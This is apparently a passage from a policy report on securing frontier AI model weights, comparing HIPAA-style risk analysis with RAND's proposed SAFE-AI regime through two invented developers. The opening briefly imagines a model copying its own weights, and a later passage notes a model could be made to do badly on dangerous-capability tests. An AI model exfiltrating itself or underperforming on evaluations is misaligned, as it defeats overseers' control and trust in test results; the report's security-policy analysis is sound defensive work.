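Other parts of the HIPAA rule fit model weights surprisingly well. The regulation in the eCFR defines confidentiality as keeping information from unauthorised "persons or processes", and its access control standard covers software programs as well as people. The same wording would cover a model that tried to copy its own weights, though HHS presumably did not have AI agents in mind.

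### Two developers analyse their risks

This example uses two invented companies. The first, Wren, has 60 staff, three of them in security, and annual revenue of $30 million. It rents its chips from a cloud provider. Its only important model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and is as capable as any in the world.

Condor has 5,000 staff, 150 of them in security, and revenue of $10 billion. It owns four data centres and has trained several models with more than 10^26 operations each. Suppose tests show that Wren's model and Condor's best model would be equally useful to someone attacking a power grid.

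HHS's guidance on risk analysis lists the elements that any method must include. For weights, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. **Find the weights.** Wren finds nine copies, two of them on a researcher's test machine. Condor finds about 3,000, some on an old cluster missing from its records.
2. **List threats and weaknesses.** Both companies could start with the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND identified. Wren's main weakness is that most of its engineers can log in to the training cluster. Condor's is the number of people and sites involved.
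3. **Check the existing measures,** including whether staff have configured them properly.
4. **Estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat,** and assign a level of risk.
5. **List the corrective actions.**

The companies must document the results, so an auditor would have something to examine from every stage. For the fourth step, HHS suggests that an organisation might average its scores for likelihood and impact. On a scale of 1 to 5, the two companies might produce these:

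| Threat | Wren: likelihood, impact, average | Condor: likelihood, impact, average |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an engineer's stolen password | 4, 5, 4.5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| A departing employee takes a copy | 2, 5, 3.5 | 3, 4, 3.5 |
| A state mounts a serious operation to steal the weights | 1, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |

Wren gives the state operation a likelihood score of 1 because few people have heard of the company. Under HHS's guidance, the likelihood of a threat helps determine whether it is "reasonably anticipated", and the rule requires protection only against reasonably anticipated threats. Wren could therefore conclude that it has no duty to defend its weights against a state. An auditor could object that spies are interested in frontier models regardless of who owns them, but the rule contains no figure the auditor could use instead of Wren's.

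Averaging also understates rare disasters. The state operation gets a 3, the same as a threat that is moderately likely and moderately harmful.

### The measures they choose

Each company then selects its measures, with the four factors in mind:

| Subject | Wren | Condor | What an auditor could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Deletes five of the nine | Shuts down the old cluster | Search storage for very large files and compare the results with the inventory |
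| Access | Six named engineers can read the weights | 40 engineers, only through software that makes copying hard | Compare the access list with the payroll; try to log in from an ordinary account |
| Encryption in storage | Yes | Yes | Inspect settings on a sample of servers |
| Encryption while the model runs | Declines; uses machines that no other customer shares | Yes, on its newer chips | Read Wren's reasons and check that the machines exist; test Condor's chips |
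| Limit on outgoing data | Declines; software raises an alert about large transfers | Hardware cap at each data centre | Send a large test file |
| Monitoring | An outside firm, in working hours | Its own team, day and night | Trigger a false alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response |

Much of this rule would be useful. Searching for copies of the weights takes almost no effort and removes some easy targets. Access control works much as it does in a hospital, including HIPAA's addressable measure of ending people's access when they leave.

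The written reasons are also useful to an auditor. Wren might write in its encryption memo that its provider cannot supply suitable chips until next year. An auditor could ask for the provider's letter, check the date of the memo and return in a year to see whether Wren had reconsidered. California's law would not provide an auditor with such a memo, since it does not require Wren to describe its security.

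HIPAA's rules on contractors would also help. A hospital must have a contract with any company that handles its patient data, requiring the company to follow the Security Rule and report security incidents. Wren's weights are in its cloud provider's data center, so a similar contract with the provider may matter more than anything Wren does in its own office.

HIPAA's backup requirement transfers badly to model weights. A developer also needs a backup, but every extra copy of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. A rule for weights should therefore limit the number of copies, which HIPAA does not do.

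### A small company with a dangerous model

Wren's defences are weaker than Condor's in four of the six rows, and the illustrative rule probably allows this. Three of the four factors favour a lighter duty, because Wren is small, has little technical capability and would find the missing measures expensive. However, a thief would gain as much from Wren's model as from Condor's.

HIPAA has the same feature, which rests on HHS's assumption in 2003 that smaller organisations carry less risk because they handle less information and have fewer staff and smaller premises. That assumption is reasonable for patient data, since a two-doctor clinic can lose only its own patients' records, but it fails for Wren.

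HHS also wrote that the rule would leave patient data "as protected as is feasible for that entity". Under the same standard, Wren's model weights might be protected only against criminals, and only during office hours.

The harm from a theft would also fall mostly on outsiders. Mitch and colleagues make this point about advanced AI generally, and conclude that market incentives are too weak to produce the necessary investment in security. In its guidance, HHS tells an organisation to measure the impact of a threat "on the organization", which would make the problem worse.

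Suppose a security measure costs c a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft by p. Let L be the developer's own loss from a theft and H the harm to everyone else. The measure is worthwhile for the developer if p × L is greater than c, and for society if p × (L + H) is greater than c.

Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 5% to 3%, so that p is 0.02. A theft would cost Wren $300 million, Condor $2 billion and the public $5 billion. The measure is worth $6 million a year to Wren, which declines it, and $40 million a year to Condor, which buys it. It would also prevent an expected $100 million a year of harm to the public, which neither company has counted. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever H is much larger than L.

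Wren also could not undo a mistake by recalling the stolen file. HIPAA requires an organisation to reduce the harmful effects of a known incident as far as practicable. A clinic can warn its patients, and a bank can replace a stolen card. Wren could warn the government and fix the flaw, but it could not stop the thief from running the model. Leaked medical records cannot be recalled either, but they do not help a thief attack a power grid. Under HIPAA, an investigator who arrives after the theft might be the first outsider to read Wren's memo.

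A drafter could fix some of this fairly easily. The guidance could tell developers to count harm to outsiders, and the rule could specify the minimum class of attacker that developers must defend against, as the EU's code does. The rule could also forbid developers from citing their size or budget as a reason for weaker protection of a dangerous model. Together, however, these changes would remove most of HIPAA's scaling.

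### RAND's SAFE-AI proposal

Mitch and colleagues offer a more suitable design, a hypothetical regime called Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI, or SAFE-AI. Congress would create it by statute, and a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce would run it. The institute would replace the department's current Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The regime combines several types of standard. Every covered developer would have to implement a minimum set of named controls, based on NIST's AI security standards once those exist. Developers of the riskiest models would also have to achieve certain outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or tampering with the weights. Developers in the upper two tiers would write a security plan for the institute to review and approve, and inspectors would compare the plan with what they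 found on site.

Training compute determines the tier. Mitch and colleagues give illustrative thresholds of 10^23 and 10^26 operations, which a board appointed by the president could change. Wren and Condor would be treated as follows:

| | Wren | Condor |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Tier | Tier 2, medium risk | Tier 1, high risk |
| Named baseline controls | Yes | Yes |
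| Duty to withstand states | No | Yes |
| Checks | Yearly audit | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| Maximum total fine, at 2% of revenue | $600,000 | $200 million |

Developers in Tier 3, below 10^23 operations, would register their models, meet the baseline and certify their own compliance.

Wren would have to do more than the HIPAA-style rule requires. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline could correspond roughly to RAND's SL3. Wren's six engineers would probably have to stop reading the weights directly and use software that makes copying hard, and Wren could not cite the cost as a reason to refuse. It would also have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

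But Condor would have to plan for attacks by states and Wren would not, although their models are equally dangerous. Tier 2 covers a thousandfold range of compute, so Wren would share it with developers that used a five-hundredth as much compute to train their models. Wren would reach the edge of Tier 1 if it doubled its compute, but it has no need to, since its model is already as good as Condor's.

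Even Condor's duty is limited, because the outcome-based standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. A state that made stealing Condor's weights a top priority might still succeed.

The company's size also affects the fines. Mitch and colleagues suggest that penalties for critical violations start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continues. They would cap total fines at a percentage of annual revenue, for example 2%, to avoid a disproportionate effect on small firms. Wren's cap would be far below $10 million. The institute's power to halt training or deployment would be a stronger threat, because a halt could ruin a company with only one model.

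### How much evidence supports the proposal

SAFE-AI draws on Mitch and colleagues' comparison of US security regimes and on 17 interviews they held between January and March 2025. They count seven regimes, though one table lists eight because it includes FedRAMP. They chose regimes that differed in who led them, what they protected and whether participation was mandatory.

Several federal experts were reluctant to be interviewed during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked at AI laboratories at the time. The comparison covers mainly US approaches. Mitch and colleagues warn that some features of the older regimes may result from political compromise, so they do not recommend copying any of them as best practice.

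Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI "high" for the security it would achieve, above a scheme for federal suppliers and an industry certification. They could not tell from public data which existing approach protects best, so the rating is a prediction based on SAFE-AI's legal force and wide coverage.

### Tiers that follow tested capability

If the tiers depended on what a model can do, Wren would move to Tier 1 as soon as tests showed that its model matched Condor's best. It would need a plan for withstanding attacks by states and would undergo government penetration tests. It might also have to install the hardware cap it had declined, or move its weights to a provider that already had one. Condor would stay in Tier 1 because of its best model. If the regime assigned tiers to models rather than companies, Condor could protect some of its older models less strictly, even though they took more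 than 10^26 operations to train.

Developers already accept the principle. Each policy studied in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) committed the company to stronger protection of its weights as the model's dangerous capabilities grew. Like LawAI, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as a first filter, and it would use tests and risk assessments to help choose safeguards. Under that approach, Wren's 5 × 10^25 operations would only be a reason to test its model.

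The difficulty is choosing the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, so even models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. A regulator could set a tier boundary on such a scale. But a general score might miss a model that is mediocre at most things and excellent at breaking into networks, so the regulator would need separate tests for the most dangerous abilities. A developer would also have a reason to make its model do badly on those tests.

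Timing is also a problem, because a final test takes place after training, when the weights already exist and a thief may have a copy. Installing hardware and vetting staff take time, so Wren would need a provisional tier before training began, based on its planned compute, its training methods and the abilities of its previous model. Tests during training could then confirm the tier or raise it. Compute would still help set the tier, but Wren would have to protect a dangerous model even if training it took little compute.

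### Case-by-case review and the cost to small firms

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by examining each developer individually. Reviewers could see that Wren's model was unusually capable for its compute and ask for stronger defences. Mitch and colleagues note that the small number of frontier developers may allow more direct and tailored oversight.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It argues that with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. But an agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

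The argument works well for Tier 1 and much less well for the rest of SAFE-AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A few companies may own many of those models, but Tier 2 starts at a hundredth of that compute and would include many more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, concludes that regulators using compute thresholds must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Individual review seems feasible if compute and quick tests first narrow the list to the few developers whose models are dangerous.

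The main objection to strict duties is that they could shut out companies like Wren. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier, and that some have given up defence work because of them. Much of the cost is fixed. Keeping two people on watch day and night takes about ten staff, allowing for holidays. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, which is 10% of Wren's revenue and 0.03% of Condor's. Requiring this of both companies would give Condor an advantage over Wren and might leave the public with fewer developers to choose from.

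This is a good reason to help Wren pay for security, but not to let it protect a dangerous model less well. The government already offers some defence contractors free penetration tests, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending such help to AI laboratories. Government teams can draw on classified intelligence about how states attack, and they can spend longer on each test. One team tested a federal agency for eight months, whereas private tests typically last two or three. The government could also help vet staff. But both services are short of capacity, and formal security clearances would exclude the foreign researchers many laboratories depend on.

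Wren could also share the cost by keeping its weights in a secure data centre that serves several developers. The institute could inspect the building once for all of them, and Wren would not need its own guards or night shift. Wren would still have to control its own engineers' access, and it would depend on the building's owner, which might be Condor.
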